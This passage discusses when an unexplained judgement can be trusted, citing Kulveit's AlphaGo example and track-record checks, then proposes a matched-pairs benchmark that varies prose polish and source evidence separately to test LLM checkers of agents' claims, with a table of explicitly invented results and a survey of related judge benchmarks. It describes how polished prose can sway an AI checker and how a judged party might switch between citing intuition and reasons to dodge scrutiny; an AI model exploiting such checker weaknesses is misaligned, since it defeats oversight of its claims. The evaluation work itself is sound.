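Kulveit's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It searches through possible sequences of moves, which it could show to a person. But it also relies on a neural network whose evaluation of a position reflects a huge number of past games. Nobody can turn that evaluation into a short argument. A human master who played only the moves easiest to justify would become a weaker player.

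He also suspects that the part of the mind that reaches a conclusion is often separate from the part that explains it. A person asked for reasons may then give a plausible argument that played little part in reaching the conclusion, much like a post-rationalised citation. If someone refutes that argument, people may discard a judgement that was better than the reason given for it.

This is a good objection to a rule that rejects every conclusion without a written argument. The best answer is to check the judge's track record instead, and Kulveit proposes something close to this. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *limits to legibility*, a speaker can't explain why teaching a friend a certain productivity method seems risky, but says they have met about a hundred similar people and that similar feelings proved right more than half the time.

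Other people can check that record by asking which cases it includes, whether it leaves out failures, and how often a guess would be right. One commenter on *limits to legibility* suggests another test, in which a player who doubts AlphaGo's move suggests one they think is better, and AlphaGo plays the game out from there. Neither test requires anyone to explain the judgement.

A track record supports a judgement only where there are enough similar cases with known outcomes. The game of Go provides such cases. A forecast about an unprecedented event has none to draw on, so nobody can tell from outside whether an unexplained judgement is expert knowledge or a guess. One commenter worries about people who appeal to intuition when asked for reasons, and then insist on their reasons when asked about their record. A checker can prevent this switch by requiring the model to state, before the check,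 whether it is relying on intuition or reasons.

### A test with matched pairs

Ordinary benchmarks can't easily separate skill at judging evidence from a bias toward polished prose, because well-supported answers are often also well written. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of polished and plain answers, and 80% of the polished ones are supported but only 20% of the plain ones are. A checker that passes every polished answer and rejects every plain one will be right 80% of the time without reading any sources.

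A better test would vary the prose and the evidence separately. For example, an agent claims that a paper gives the baseline's score as 52.3. The experimenter writes a polished and a plain version of the agent's answer, and prepares one copy of the paper that gives 52.3 and another that gives 49.0. The checker judges all four combinations, and its verdict should depend only on which copy of the paper it was given.

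The results should include the false acceptance rate (the share of unsupported answers that the checker accepts) and the false rejection rate (the share of supported answers that it rejects). The table shows invented results for three checkers.

| Checker | Polished: false acceptance | Polished: false rejection | Plain: false acceptance | Plain: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the prose | 90% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
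| Judges only the evidence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Judges the evidence but likes polish | 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The checker that reads only the prose passes the same share of supported and unsupported answers within each style, so its two rates add up to 100%. Any checker whose rates add up to clearly less than 100% is getting some information from the evidence.

The last checker has that ability, but polish makes it accept more arguments, whether or not they are sound. False acceptance rises by 15 points and false rejection falls by 15. The study of plausible explanations also distinguishes a change in how readily a judge accepts answers from a change in how well it tells right from wrong.

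A person would have to confirm that both versions in each pair make the same claims with the same conditions, because removing "may" from a sentence changes the claim as well as the style. The edited evidence must also look natural, or the checker might react to how odd the edit looks. The checker should also have to give a reason for its verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores the reason as well as the verdict, because a judge can easily reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

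### How near existing benchmarks come

Some tests already keep the prose fixed and change the evidence. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) swaps or removes the medical report behind each statement. A verifier passes if this makes it any worse at identifying supported statements, which is a lenient standard. A stricter part of the study uses pairs of cases with the same statement but different reports, so a verifier that ignores the reports can't tell the two cases apart.

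Jeffries also kept each answer fixed while changing the wording of the tool's output. Every answer was false, so that part of his study measures false acceptance but not false rejection.

Other tests keep the content the same and change the prose. *Judging the Judges* varies the formatting, but it measures which answer a judge prefers, and the judge has no evidence to consult. The study of plausible explanations is closer to testing whether a checker can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one, because the judge can see the image and has to decide whether the answer is right.

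Better-known benchmarks don't control the prose in this way. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes JudgeBench as pairing a correct response with an incorrect one, and ContextualJudgeBench as having judges assess responses against a supplied text. The responses differ in wording as well as quality, so a judge might choose correctly because of the wording.

None of these tests combines both changes, but two could be extended. The radiology study could rewrite its statements in a different style as well as swapping the reports, and the image study could change the images while keeping the explanations fixed.
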